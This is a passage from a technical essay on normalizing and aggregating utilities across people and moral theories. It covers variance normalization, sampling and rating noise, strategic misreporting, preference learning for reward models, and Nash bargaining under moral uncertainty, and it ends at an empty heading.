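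The choice of β(s) affects only the cost, which is lowest when β(s) is the mean of Q in that situation. The theory then wants its votes to be as large as possible, which means choosing the smallest α that the budget allows. Setting the total cost equal to nk gives

α² = (1/n) Σ σ²(s),

where the sum runs over the n situations and σ²(s) is the variance of Q across the actions in s. So α is the square root of the average variance, as in step 4.

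Suppose an episode has two steps with two actions at each, and a theory's values differ by 10 at the first step and by 2 at the second. The variances are 25 and 1, so α is √13, or about 3.6. The votes are ±1.39 at the first step and ±0.28 at the second, and the first decision uses 3.85 of the budget of 4. If the gap were the same at both steps, each decision would use 2.

The credences multiply the votes afterwards and do not change the budgets. Ecoffet and Lehman show why with an example that gives deontology a credence of 40% and utilitarianism 60%. If the credences scaled the budgets, the votes would be √0.4 = 0.63 and √0.6 = 0.77, and utilitarianism would win. Splitting deontology into two versions with 20% each, both still opposed to pulling the switch, would raise its total to 2√0.2 = 0.89, and deontology would win. The random-favorite distribution has a similar weakness, since the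 opponents of A scored more when they divided into supporters of B and supporters of C.

The derivation also assumes that the sequence of situations is fixed, which Ecoffet and Lehman call a strong simplifying assumption. It is false for almost any agent worth training, because the agent's actions affect which situations it faces next. In their own trolley problems, for example, the agent has to walk to the switch. Without the assumption, a vote not only helps one action win but also affects which decisions come next and how much of everyone's budget they will use. Ecoffet and Lehman raise the concern that under Nash voting, in which theories allocate their votes freely, a theory might gain by steering the agent into situations where its rivals have a lot at stake and use up their budgets. They did not investigate whether this happens.

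### Weights that depend on their own effects

Without the assumption, the method is circular. The weights determine what the agent does, its actions determine which situations it visits, and those situations determine the weights. Ecoffet and Lehman constructed an example in which this loop never settles.

An agent has 50% credence in each of two theories and first chooses whether to go left or right. Theory 1 values going right at 100 and going left at 0, and Theory 2 has the opposite values. Both have a variance of 2,500 for this choice. The agent then faces a second choice, on which the two theories agree. After going left, the second choice makes a difference of 4 to Theory 1 and 20 to Theory 2. After going right, it makes a difference of 20 to Theory 1 and 4 to Theory 2.

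If the agent's policy is to go left, Theory 1's average variance is (2,500 + 4) / 2 = 1,252 and Theory 2's is (2,500 + 100) / 2 = 1,300. Theory 1's smaller variance gives it more weight, so the vote favors going right. If the agent then changes its policy to going right, the variances swap and the vote favors going left.

| Policy | Theory 1's variance | Theory 2's variance | Score for left | Score for right |
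|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1,252 | 1,300 | −0.01317 | 0.01317 |
| Go right | 1,300 | 1,252 | 0.01317 | −0.01317 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1,276 | 1,276 | 0 | 0 |

Only the coin toss is consistent with the weights it produces. It is also stable, since an agent that went left more than half the time would lower Theory 2's weight, which would push it back towards going right. Variance-SARSA can't settle on the coin toss, because its final policy always takes the action with the highest score.

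Ecoffet and Lehman therefore outlined a variant, Variance-PG, which gradually adjusts each action's probability in the direction of the normalized vote. They hypothesized that it would always converge if training were perfect, but did not test it. They kept the simpler algorithm because its variances converged in all their experiments, though they oscillated somewhat around the balance point in the problem with the guard.

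With these numbers, the cycle occurs only if the credence in Theory 1 is between 49.5% and 50.5%. If the larger second-stage difference were 100 instead of 20, the range would be 41% to 59%.

A loop that settles can be worse than one that oscillates, because designers can notice oscillation, whereas an agent that settles appears to have converged normally. Suppose we swap the second-stage stakes, so that after going left the difference is 20 for Theory 1 and 4 for Theory 2. An agent that goes left now gives Theory 2 the larger weight, and Theory 2 favors going left. An agent that goes right gives Theory 1 the larger weight, and Theory 1 favors going right. Each policy reinforces itself, so the outcome depends on which one the agent happened to try first in training. Variance-PG would not help, because it would settle on one side or the other.

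In this loop, the agent's behaviour affects only which situations are counted. Variance-SARSA still counts every action within a situation equally, so the doomsday option affected it even though the agent never chose doomsday. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that future work might count only the actions that the current policy takes. But if the policy always took the same action in a given situation, every theory would have a variance of zero. The rule would therefore need an agent that sometimes varies its choice, and the amount of variation would help set the weights.

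### Breaking the loop

The simplest remedy is to stop updating the variances. Ecoffet and Lehman cite a 2003 result by Russell and Zimdars which implies that, with constant variances, training on the separate theories is equivalent to training on a single reward, the weighted sum of their scores. The problem is then ordinary reinforcement learning, and the weights no longer respond to the agent's behavior.

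The designers still have to decide which situations to average over before they fix the variances, and they could use the random-favorite idea to do this. They would simulate episodes in which the agent follows one theory's favorite policy throughout, draw the theory for each episode at random in proportion to its credence, and record the situations the agent reaches. In the example, half the episodes go left and half go right, so both variances are 1,276 and both theories have equal weight. The weights don't affect this distribution, so there is no loop as long as the designers also compute the action values from these simulated episodes. The problems with ties and false favorites would remain, and a theory with a small credence could still bring in some strange situations, though only in proportion to its credence.

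Fixed variances can also go badly wrong if the agent later learns that the stakes are unlike those in its records. A commenter on *Best utility normalisation method to date?* gives an example involving the size of the universe. Suppose the differences in value between options under total utilitarianism are proportional to how many people the universe can hold, and there is a 1% chance that this number is a thousand times larger than expected. The square root of the average variance then corresponds to a universe a hundred times the expected size. Total utilitarianism will therefore have a hundredth of its usual influence on every later decision if the universe turns out to be ordinary, and ten times its usual influence if it turns out to be large. Armstrong replied that one could normalize separately for each possible size, but noted that total utilitarianism would then count each person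 for less in a larger universe.

### Later work

Dividing by a standard deviation taken from the system's own behavior is now familiar from training language models on several rewards at once. GDPO, a method from January 2026, divides each reward by its standard deviation over answers the model has just produced. This can create the same sort of loop, because the standard deviation shrinks as the model learns to satisfy a reward, and the few remaining differences then count for more. But GDPO combines training signals, and it doesn't require the rewards to have equal influence.

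*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025), which also addresses moral uncertainty in machines, adjusts the credences instead of the scales. Szabo and Modgil argue that an agent should trust a theory less where circumstances make its verdicts unreliable. In their example, a firefighting robot in a country under blockade can save either a store of insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. The utilitarian case for the insulin depends on a forecast that the blockade will continue, and the robot has too little time and computing power to forecast well. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply the utilitarian credence by 0.1 for the left room only. After renormalization, credences of 60% in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology become 13% and 87% for that room and stay the same for the other.

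Giving each action its own credences can make the robot choose an action that every theory ranks below another. In a second example, one theory rates left at 1 and right at 0, and another rates left at 4 and right at 3. The adjusted credences in the two theories are 60% and 40% for left, but 13% and 87% for right, so left scores 2.2 and right scores 2.61. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every subgroup reverses in the combined figures, and argue that the result is not necessarily a defect.

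This particular reversal depends on where the second theory's scale begins. If we subtract 3 from both of its ratings, which leaves its preferences unchanged, left scores 1 and right scores 0. A constant added to a theory's ratings cancels out only if every option's total uses the same credences. Combining Szabo and Modgil's adjustment with variance normalization would therefore require a zero point for each theory as well as a unit. Z-scores would provide one by setting each theory's mean to zero. With two equally probable options, every theory that prefers left would rate it at 1 and right at −1, so the robot could never go against a unanimous preference. With three or more options it still could, because one theory might rate two options just above and just below its mean while another rated both far above its own mean.

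## Can the variance be measured from people's answers?

The calculations so far assume that Ana's and Ben's utilities are known. A real group has to learn its members' utilities by asking, and if there are thousands of options, it can ask about only a few. Calculations in this section are original unless a source is named.

The natural method is for the group to draw n options at random from the reference distribution, find each person's utility for every option drawn, and compute the standard deviation for each person. More probable options are drawn more often, so the sample needs no further weighting.

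We can find the utilities by asking questions about gambles, like the one that fixed Ana's utilities for B and C. We set Ben's utilities for A and B at 0 and 10, then ask him what chance of B, with C otherwise, would make a gamble exactly as good as A. If he answers 90%, his utility for C must be −90, because 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0.

A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposed judging normalization rules by ease of sampling, and thought some sort of variance would probably do best. Rules that require a search through all possible actions or policies are often impractical. For example, twenty yes-or-no decisions allow about a million policies.

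Range normalization needs each person's best and worst options, which a sample can easily miss. If we drop D from the list and give C a probability of one in a million, we need about three million draws for a 95% chance of finding C. A much smaller sample would probably miss it, which would put Ben's range at 10 instead of 100 and make his weight ten times too large. Under variance normalization, missing C raises his weight by only 0.02%, because such a rare option adds almost nothing to his variance.

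### How far off a sample can be

The size of the sampling error depends on the kurtosis of a person's utilities, a measure of how much of the variance comes from rare extremes. To compute it, we measure the distance of each option's utility from the mean in standard deviations, raise it to the fourth power and take the average. Cleo's utilities take two equally probable values, so their kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

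With n draws and a kurtosis of k, the typical relative error in the standard deviation is about

√((k − 1) / (4n)).

The estimated variance is an average of squared distances, and the relative error of that average is √((k − 1)/n). Taking the square root to get the standard deviation halves the relative error to √((k − 1)/(4n)), which is where the 4 comes from.

If a person's utilities follow a normal distribution, 100 draws give an error of 7%. If C has a probability of 1% and A and B share the rest equally, Ben's utilities have a kurtosis of about 60, and 100 draws give an error of 38%. Nearly all of that error comes from chance variation in how often C is drawn.

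| Times C turns up in 100 draws | Chance | Ben's measured standard deviation | His weight compared with the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 5.0 | 2.14 |
| 1 | 37% | 10.7 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 18% | 14.2 | 0.75 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 16.9 or more | 0.63 or less |

So 37% of samples miss C altogether, which more than doubles Ben's weight. Cutting his typical error to 10% would take about 1,500 draws, compared with 50 for someone whose utilities follow a normal distribution. Ivy objects to 1% of the options and is indifferent among the rest. In the 37% of samples that contain none of the options she objects to, she looks indifferent to everything and gets no say.

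Missing C distorts Ben's weight less under rules that are less sensitive to extremes. It multiplies his weight by 1.36 if we normalize by the mean absolute difference and by 1.17 under MADAM. Ease of sampling is therefore a good argument against range normalization, but it supports these two rules at least as strongly as it supports variance normalization.

Large groups do not solve the problem. If everyone answers questions about the same 100 options, the weights of all the people like Ben rise or fall together, and in 37% of cases the result for a group split evenly between people like Ana and people like Ben is a tie when A should win easily. If everyone gets a separate sample, the random errors average out but a bias remains, because a sample that misses C raises a person's weight by more than a sample that includes C twice lowers it. People like Ben then get about 34% too much weight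 on average.

The group chose the reference distribution, so it knows that C has a probability of 1%. A better remedy is to ask everybody about C, sample only from the other options, and combine the two parts using the known probabilities. This removes almost all of Ben's error. But somebody has to guess which rare options are extreme for at least one person, and Ben has no reason to help, since mentioning C lowers his weight.

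### Noisy answers

People asked the same question twice often give different answers. If these errors are unrelated to a person's true utilities, the measured variance is the true variance plus the variance of the errors. If the errors vary as much as the true utilities, the measured variance is double the true variance, the standard deviation is √2 times as large, and the person's weight falls by 29%.

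If the noise in everyone's answers is proportional to their true spread, all weights fall by the same factor and the relative weights stay the same. People lose influence if their answers are noisier than average relative to their true spread, perhaps because they are in a hurry or find questions about gambles confusing.

Small errors in answers to gamble questions have especially large effects when an option is extreme. Ben's answer of 90% puts C at −90. An answer of 95% would have put C at −190 and raised his standard deviation from 10.7 to 20.0, nearly halving his weight.

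We can correct for noise by asking each person about each option twice. If the errors in the two rounds are independent, the covariance between a person's first and second answers equals the true variance. For someone whose two rounds have a correlation of 0.5, the true standard deviation is √0.5, or about 0.71, times the measured one.

It is less obvious whether we should correct for it. In *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, Sočan (2026) studied the related problem of when two people from different groups who get the same score on a psychological test can be expected to have the same level of the trait. The test must work the same way in both groups, so that people with the same level of the trait have the same expected score. The groups must also have the same average level of the trait and the same reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects the trait. Sočan adds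 that the distortion can be small if the reliabilities are high and similar.

An extreme rating is more likely to be a mistake when it comes from someone who answers noisily. Suppose half of a person's measured variance is noise, and an option appears to lie one measured standard deviation above her mean. Our best estimate is that it lies 0.71 of her true standard deviations above it. After dividing her scores by her measured standard deviation, a group that wants the most accurate estimate of the normalized total should therefore shrink them by another 29%. A group that wants to give her an equal say should instead raise them by 41%, which also adds more of her errors to the total.

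### Ratings on a fixed scale

Most researchers ask for ratings instead of asking about gambles, and they have long known that people use rating scales differently. Fischer and Milfont (2010), in *Standardization in psychological research*, describe two habits. In acquiescent responding, a person's answers are all too high or too low, whatever the question. In extreme responding, a person's answers are nearer the ends of the scale than their real views. Subtracting each person's mean corrects the first habit, and dividing by each person's standard deviation corrects the second.

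Psychologists can't be sure they are correcting a response habit because, as Fischer and Milfont point out, there is no objective measure of the true level of an attitude. Someone who ticks only 1s and 5s may just have strong opinions. This matters less for variance normalization, which by design removes differences in how strongly people feel overall. It uses only the ratios between a person's utility gaps, and a habit that stretches all the gaps equally doesn't change those ratios.

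Standardization also introduces distortions, because each person's standardized scores on a survey add up to zero. Someone who loves all five proposals on a survey can therefore get the same scores as someone who hates all five. This does no harm if the group must pick one of the five, but the scores cannot show whether either person would prefer to drop them all. Standardization also creates false trade-offs. If the scores for the five proposals have equal variances, the correlations between them must average −0.25, even if people's opinions of the proposals are unrelated.

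The ends of the scale cause a different distortion. Suppose Ben rates A at 4, B at 5 and C at 1 on a scale from 1 to 5. His gap between A and C is now three times his gap between A and B, instead of nine times. With a probability of 1% on C, his preference for B over A comes to 1.65 standard deviations instead of 0.94, while Ana's preference for A over B stays at 2.0. The short scale hides much of his dislike of C and gives him more influence over the choice between A and B.

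Fischer and Milfont mention an alternative, "percent of maximum possible" scores, which measure where an answer lies between the lowest and highest points of the scale. This resembles range normalization but uses the ends of the questionnaire's scale instead of the person's own best and worst options, so it leaves both habits uncorrected.

Researchers who collect human ratings of AI output often standardize them by person. In *Who is a Better Talker* (2025), 25 people each rated 10,457 AI-generated videos of talking heads. The researchers converted each person's ratings to z-scores, excluded unreliable raters, rescaled the remaining scores to run from 0 to 5 and averaged them. Since everybody rated the same videos, differences between people's standard deviations can't come from which videos they happened to see. *QoNext* (2025) also used z-scores for 15,768 ratings of question-and-answer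 pairs, but its more than 70 raters did up to four sessions of 54 randomized pairs each. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, the sampling error in a person's standard deviation would be about 10% after one session and 5% after four. Z-scoring could therefore easily give two people with identical tastes weights that differ by a tenth.

Standardizing scores cannot remove real disagreement or error. For *CogManip* (2026), a test of how manipulative language models are in conversation, human annotators and an AI judge scored 1,680 dialogues. Some annotators' scores ran from 0 to 120, while most of the AI judge's fell between 20 and 40. The correlation between the two sets was 0.459 after standardization. If the two sets of scores were equally noisy measures of the same thing, the noise would vary slightly more than the true scores, and would cut a person's weight under variance normalization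 by 32%.

*ReasonEdit* (2026) collected ratings from 1 to 5 for critiques of edited images. It avoided z-scores because such ratings are discrete and far from normally distributed, and instead replaced each rating with its percentile among that annotator's own ratings. For example, if an annotator gives a 4 to 80% of the items and a 5 to the rest, each 4 becomes 40 and each 5 becomes 90, the midpoints of the two groups' percentile ranges. This keeps each annotator's ranking but discards the size of the gaps. Little information is lost when the ratings are only whole numbers from 1 to 5, but much more is lost when people have answered careful questions about gambles.

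The raters in all these studies were judging quality, on which one might hope for agreement, so it was reasonable to treat a wide spread as a rating habit. Preferences can differ in spread for other reasons. Ivy's ratings would cluster more tightly than Cleo's because Ivy objects to fewer things, and standardizing would magnify her objections.

### Lying about an option that will not win

Ben can also change his weight on purpose. Suppose again that D is off the list, C has a probability of 1%, and A and B share the rest. If Ben and Ana are both honest, A beats B by 2.00 to 0.94. But if Ben reports C as 5 instead of −90, his standard deviation falls from 10.7 to just under 5, and B wins by 2.01 to 2.00. He runs little risk of making C win, because C's total is only 1.01.

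Range normalization encourages the opposite lie. In *Comparing Utilities*, Demski expects that people would push every rating to the top or bottom of the scale, turning the method into approval voting, in which each voter accepts or rejects each option. Variance normalization penalizes that exaggeration, but it rewards people for hiding strong feelings about options that have no chance of being chosen.

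Ana can copy Ben's trick by reporting C as 5 instead of 0. Her standard deviation also falls slightly, and A, B and C tie at 2.01 each. The group might then choose C, which Ben hates and Ana likes no better than B.

The claim that people do best by reporting their preferences honestly under variance normalization goes back at least to Coleman's 1982 derivation of an equivalent voting method. Cotton-Barratt, who argued for variance normalization in the 2013 manuscript *Geometric reasons for normalising variance to aggregate preferences*, reached a similar result. According to Armstrong, that result holds when participants don't know each other's utility functions, whereas Demski describes it as holding when they all share the same beliefs about how probable the outcomes are.

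The budget argument for variance normalization connects the two conditions. It gives a voter reason to answer honestly if she thinks that the chance of a close race between two options is proportional to the product of their reference probabilities. She must therefore know nothing about other people's preferences that would make some races more likely than the reference distribution implies. Every voter must hold this belief, because anyone who doesn't will have a reason to lie.

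In Ben's case, the distribution implies that about 4% of close races involve C. If he believes that, honesty is worth more than twice as much to him as the lie, because an honest report protects him against C. The lie is better only if he thinks fewer than about 1.3% of close races involve C. He probably thinks so if he knows Ana, who, like him, prefers A to C.

According to Demski, the voting theorist Jameson Quinn warned that voters do not in practice share beliefs about election results, and that the strategic voting encouraged by quadratic voting is particularly bad. Demski did not fully understand the reasoning, but concluded that range normalization was probably better in practice. The three-way tie with C suggests one way it could be better. Merrill, whose standard-score voting system also uses z-scores, recommended that system only for a "mathematically knowledgeable electorate".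 Accurate Democracy, which reproduces Merrill's text, adds that an interactive ballot showing voters their standardized scores makes the rule easier to understand.

Armstrong notes that any normalization that always gives a Pareto-optimal result and is not a dictatorship can sometimes reward lying. But a group can make lying less attractive by keeping the answers secret, or by collecting them long before anyone knows which options will be in contention. If Ben has to rate C while it might still become a serious rival to B, calling it a 5 is risky. This is another advantage of fixing one broad scale in advance.

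### Learning from comparisons

Companies that train language models usually collect comparisons instead of ratings. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score, and train the language model to produce answers that score highly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of this work, notes that most of the methods it covers use only these comparisons and that each annotator's own reward function is not observed.

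A single comparison shows which answer a person prefers, but not by how much. The standard Bradley–Terry model estimates the size of the gap from how consistently the person chooses. If Ana picks A over B 75% of the time, her estimated gap is 1.1, and if Ben picks B over A 95% of the time, his is 2.9. For someone who always picks the same answer, the gap would be infinite. The unit of a learned utility therefore depends on how consistent a person is, which may have little to do with how much she cares. This is a good reason to standardize each person's learned utilities before adding them up.

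To measure the variance of each person's utilities, developers need a separate set of utilities for each person. According to *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), current practice does not distinguish between users, which amounts to assuming a single user whose preferences are the population's average. The paper proposes reward models that take the user into account and can predict the preferences of people who were not among the original raters.

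Pooling everyone's comparisons does not avoid the choice of reference distribution. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to choices made by different people amounts to using the Borda rule, so the ranking of the answers depends on which alternatives the annotators see.

For example, if half the annotators are like Ana and half are like Ben, the model learns that A is better than B whenever C appears more often than D. The process that produces the answers in effect determines the reference distribution.

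In practice, that process is often the language model itself. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Dai and Fleisig's point that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast range of answers, and the model changes while people are still comparing them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines the variance of a reward model over the answers that a given language model is likely to produce. The same reward model can therefore have a large variance for one language model and a small one for another. If developers measured each person's variance in this way, people's relative weights would shift as the language model learned.

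### Averaging learned preferences

In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) assume that each person's preferences are already known and ask how to combine them into one rule that will be used repeatedly to rank items. A list of numbers describes each item's features, and a scoring vector lists each person's weights for those features. Baharav and colleagues set every scoring vector to length 1.

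If the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, setting every vector to length 1 is the same as variance normalization, because the standard deviation of a person's scores is then proportional to the length of her vector. Otherwise the two can differ. If the first feature has twice the standard deviation of the second and all vectors have length 1, someone who cares only about the first feature has scores with twice the spread of someone who cares only about the second. By the standard of equal variance, the first person then has twice the say of the second.

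Even when everyone's vector has the same length, a plain average favors the majority beyond its share of the population. Suppose 60% of people share one vector, 40% share another at right angles to it, and items are equally likely to lie in any direction. The groups disagree about half of all pairs of items, and the average matches the minority's preference on 37% of those pairs. If the vectors are 150 degrees apart, it matches on only about a quarter of the disputed pairs. Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean, which minimizes the weighted sum of squared angles to people's vectors. Here it lies 40% of the way from the majority's vector to the minority's, so it matches the minority's preference on 40% of disputed pairs in both cases. They prove that when items are distributed this way, a group that makes up a given share of the population agrees with the resulting rankings on at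 least that share of pairs in the long run.

In the three real datasets Baharav and colleagues tested, people's vectors were similar and every rule easily met this standard. The rules performed differently only when the researchers selected subsets of people who disagreed more. On data like the full datasets, the choice of rule for combining people's preferences may therefore matter little.

Learned preferences are also open to manipulation. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied strategic reporting under this kind of averaging in a population split into a majority and a minority. They started from the Moral Machine project, which collected the public's answers to trolley problems about self-driving cars, and a later proposal to fit a linear model to each person's answers and average the models.

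In the right-angle example, if the 60% know what the 40% will report, they can report a vector turned 42 degrees from their true one, away from the minority's. The parts of the two reports perpendicular to the majority's true direction then cancel, so the average points in that direction and the majority wins every dispute. Setting all vectors to length 1 does not prevent this, because the false vector is as long as the true one. The minority cannot cancel an honest majority report in the same way, because its 40% share is too small.

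## Would a bargaining rule remove the need for a reference distribution?

Variance normalization needs a reference distribution to set each person's unit of utility. A bargaining rule needs no units, so it might not need a reference distribution. John Nash proposed the best-known bargaining rule in 1950. Calculations in this section without a named source are original.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, applied Nash's rule to a person unsure which moral theory is right. They wanted to make precise a suggestion by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others that moral theories could act like delegates who bargain and vote in a parliament. Their model includes the bargaining but not the voting.

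### How the rule works

Each party has a disagreement point d, the utility it would get if the parties failed to agree. The Nash bargaining solution is the option x that maximizes

Π (u(x) − d)^p,

which is the product, over all the parties, of each party's gain raised to the power p. For a moral theory, p is its credence, and for people it is their share of the group. The rule excludes any option that would leave a party below its disagreement point. Lotteries count as options too, so the parties can settle on a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B.

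Tripling Ana's utilities triples her gain from every option. This multiplies every product by the same number, 3^p, so their order stays the same. Adding a constant to her utilities changes nothing, because the constant cancels when we subtract d. The rule therefore needs no measure of spread. Splitting a theory into two identical versions also makes no difference, since their exponents add up to the original credence.

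In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, one theory rates options A, B and C at 1, 0.7 and 0, the other rates them at 0, 0.7 and 1, and both rate the disagreement point at 0. If the credence in the first theory is between 0.3 and 0.7, the Nash solution is B, and the credence-weighted sum of utilities is also highest for B. But if that credence is 0.8, the sum is highest for A, whereas the Nash solution is a lottery with a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of B.

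### The weights inside the product

Maximizing the product is the same as maximizing its logarithm, Σ p log(u(x) − d). Let s be a party's utility at the solution. A small move away from the solution that changes each party's utility by Δ changes this sum by about

Σ p Δ / (s − d).

No available move can make that positive, because the solution is the maximum. Lotteries let the parties move a small step towards any option by giving it a small probability, so no option can have a higher value of Σ p u(x) / (s − d) than the solution has. The Nash solution therefore also maximizes a weighted sum of utilities, in which each party's weight is its credence divided by its gain.

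In the example with a credence of 0.8, the lottery is worth 0.8 to the first theory and 0.467 to the second. The weights are 0.8/0.8 = 1 and 0.2/0.467 = 0.43. With these weights, A and B tie at 1 and C scores 0.43, so the solution can mix A and B. The first theory's weight is 2.3 times the second's, although its credence is four times as high.

The bargaining rule still compares the parties' utilities, using each party's gain as its unit. A party that gains little gets a large weight, whereas "max-actual" normalization gives the largest weight to a party that has already got its way. Under both rules, the weights and the outcome depend on each other, but the bargaining rule has only one consistent solution. The logarithm is concave, so if some option benefits everyone, only one combination of utilities maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the gains.

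### What the parties fall back on

The rule needs a zero for each party, the disagreement point, but not a unit. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if moral theories failed to agree, since they negotiate only metaphorically. They suggest looking for a point that makes the rule give satisfactory answers. Their candidates include the worst utility each party could get from any available option, the worst it could get on the Pareto frontier, and the result of some outside default, such as doing nothing. They also consider the "random dictator" point, the average utility a party would get if one party were picked to decide by a lottery with odds equal to the credences.

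The random dictator lottery is the same distribution over options as the one that draws a random person's favorite, so this version of bargaining still uses a reference distribution. It uses each person's mean utility under that distribution instead of the variance. The mean under any other distribution could also serve as the disagreement point. The table shows what Ana and Ben, with equal shares, would agree on if the options were A, B and C.

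| Disagreement point | Ana's | Ben's | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of all three options | 0 | −90 | A for certain |
| Worst on the Pareto frontier | 0 | 0 | A or B, 50% each |
| Random dictator | 5 | 5 | A or B, 50% each |
| Random option, with C at 1% | 4.95 | 4.05 | A 54.5%, B 45.5% |
| Random option, with C at 10% | 4.5 | −4.5 | A 95%, B 5% |

C is never part of the agreement, but it can change the outcome from an even lottery to a certain win for Ana. The results in the last two rows also depend on C's probability, as variance normalization does, but they change more gradually. With C at 1%, variance normalization would choose A outright.

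Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave the random dictator point undefined when a theory has several tied favorites and other theories are not indifferent between them. This disagreement point also preserves Quinn's veto over K, the compromise worth 8 to both Ana and Ben. A randomly chosen person would always pick A or B, and Quinn slightly prefers both to K. Any lottery that includes K would therefore leave Quinn below the disagreement point, so the rule excludes K, even if Quinn is one person in a thousand. If the disagreement point instead gives each person their worst outcome on the Pareto frontier, the solution assigns K a probability of 99.7%.

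Unlike theories, people often face a definite outcome if they fail to agree, but using that outcome as the disagreement point can be unfair. Suppose that if Ana walked out, A would happen with 80% probability and B with 20%. The Nash solution is then a 3/8 chance of A and a 5/8 chance of K, which is worth 8.75 to Ana and 5 to Ben. If the fallback were a coin toss between A and B, the Nash solution would be K, worth 8 to each. The rule favors people with better fallbacks, so a group that wants its members to have equal say has to replace the real disagreement point with a hypothetical one.

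### Adding an option that nobody wants

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare bargaining with expected choice-worthiness under a structural normalization, such as range or variance normalization. They first consider irrelevant options. Abdullah, who gives out grants, has four proposals and is unsure whether only humans matter morally or all sentient creatures do.

| Proposal | All species matter | Only humans matter |
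|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Adding the rat experiment to the list can change the choice among the other options under both variance normalization and the Nash solution, although it seems that it should not, since the experiment is worse than cash on both theories. Suppose Abdullah has equal credence in the two theories. Without the rat experiment, variance normalization with equal probabilities picks the disease project. With it, the standard deviation of the all-species theory rises from 4.1 to 28.4, and cash wins by 2.45 to 2.42. The Nash solution also switches from the disease project to cash if the disagreement point is the worst available option for each theory. Both rules still pick the disease project if they are applied only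 to the Pareto frontier. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the two approaches are about equally good on this point.

### One negotiation or several

In another of their examples, Jenny faces two independent choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people. She has 50% credence in total utilitarianism and 50% in common-sense morality.

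| Combination | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

Killing one person is better by 1 on the utilitarian theory and worse by 19 on the common-sense theory. Funding extinction risk reduction is better by 19 on the utilitarian theory and worse by 1 on the common-sense theory.

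Suppose the theories bargain over the two choices separately, with the worst available option as the disagreement point. If two theories disagree about two options, the Nash solution is a lottery with odds equal to their credences, however large the stakes. Jenny therefore tosses a coin for each choice, so all four combinations are equally likely and the expected value is 0 on both theories.

Now suppose they bargain over the four combinations together. Each theory's worst result on the Pareto frontier is −10. Letting two die and funding extinction risk gives each theory a gain of 19 over that, for a product of 361. Killing one and funding extinction risk gives gains of 20 and 0, so the product is 0, as it is for letting two die and helping the homeless. No lottery does better than 361, so Jenny lets the two die and funds extinction risk, which both theories rate at 9.

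Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. Bargaining over everything at once respects the stakes but is impractical, and they regard any smaller grouping of decisions as arbitrary. They say that expected choice-worthiness has no direct counterpart to it if the theories treat the two issues as separable. This holds for a broad scale. The two theories assign the same four numbers in a different order, so a broad scale with equal probabilities gives them the same unit, and Jenny makes the same choices whether she decides the issues separately or together. But a narrow scale produces two ties, as separate bargaining does.

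Gustafsson's example of the forthcoming paper raises a similar problem. If the two theories bargain only after the paper appears, they agree on a 60% chance of the favored theory's best option and a 40% chance of the compromise. This has an expected value of 3.64 on each theory, which is better than the 3.4 from a narrow scale but worse than the 4 they could get by bargaining in advance.

### Theories with very little credence

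Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, traces the problem of tiny credences dominating expected choice-worthiness to expected value theory, which has the same difficulty with tiny probabilities of huge payoffs. Bargaining is not completely immune to it either. Suppose theory 1 prefers option a and theory 2 prefers option b. According to Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, the Nash solution is b for certain if

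p₂/p₁ > [(u₁(a) − u₁(b)) / (u₁(b) − u₁(d))] × [(u₂(b) − u₂(d)) / (u₂(b) − u₂(a))].

The right-hand side is tiny when the disagreement point is catastrophic for theory 1 but not much worse than *a* for theory 2. Theory 1 then has very little bargaining power, because it would lose so much if bargaining failed.

Sophie's case meets this condition if we take the disagreement point from all the decisions she might ever face. On her utilitarian theory, the worst possible outcome is about ten billion lives worse than telling the murderer the truth, which loses only 4 lives. She must then tell the truth if her credence in absolutism exceeds about one in 2.5 billion, only twice the threshold of one in five billion under range normalization. If the disagreement point depends only on the choice at hand, she lies with a probability of 99%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think bargaining is somewhat more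 resistant to domination by a theory with a tiny credence, but they don't think it is settled that such domination is a fault.

### Splitting a budget or tossing a coin

The 2019 draft tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of expected choice-worthiness. It objected to the small-worlds problem and to the way the rule treats lotteries. Suppose James is torn between a theory that favors fighting poverty and one that favors animal welfare, and each theory's value rises in proportion to the money spent on its cause. Expected choice-worthiness gives everything to one cause, unless the two tie. Many people would rather split the money, and the Nash solution can recommend this, but it rates tossing a weighted coin for the whole budget as equally good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that these people would accept the coin.

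The published version of 2024 is more favorable to bargaining. Its abstract calls it an open question which approach is superior.

In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd defends splitting a budget in proportion to credences, and points out that Nash bargaining supports this split under the worst-option and random dictator points if both theories value money linearly, but often doesn't if they value it nonlinearly. Suppose a theory with 60% credence values the share h spent on global health at √h, and a theory with 40% credence values the rest at 1 − h. With the random dictator point, global health gets about 50% of the budget instead of 60%. The first theory is risk-averse, so by that theory's standards it is worth giving up some money to avoid the lottery.

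### The moral marketplace

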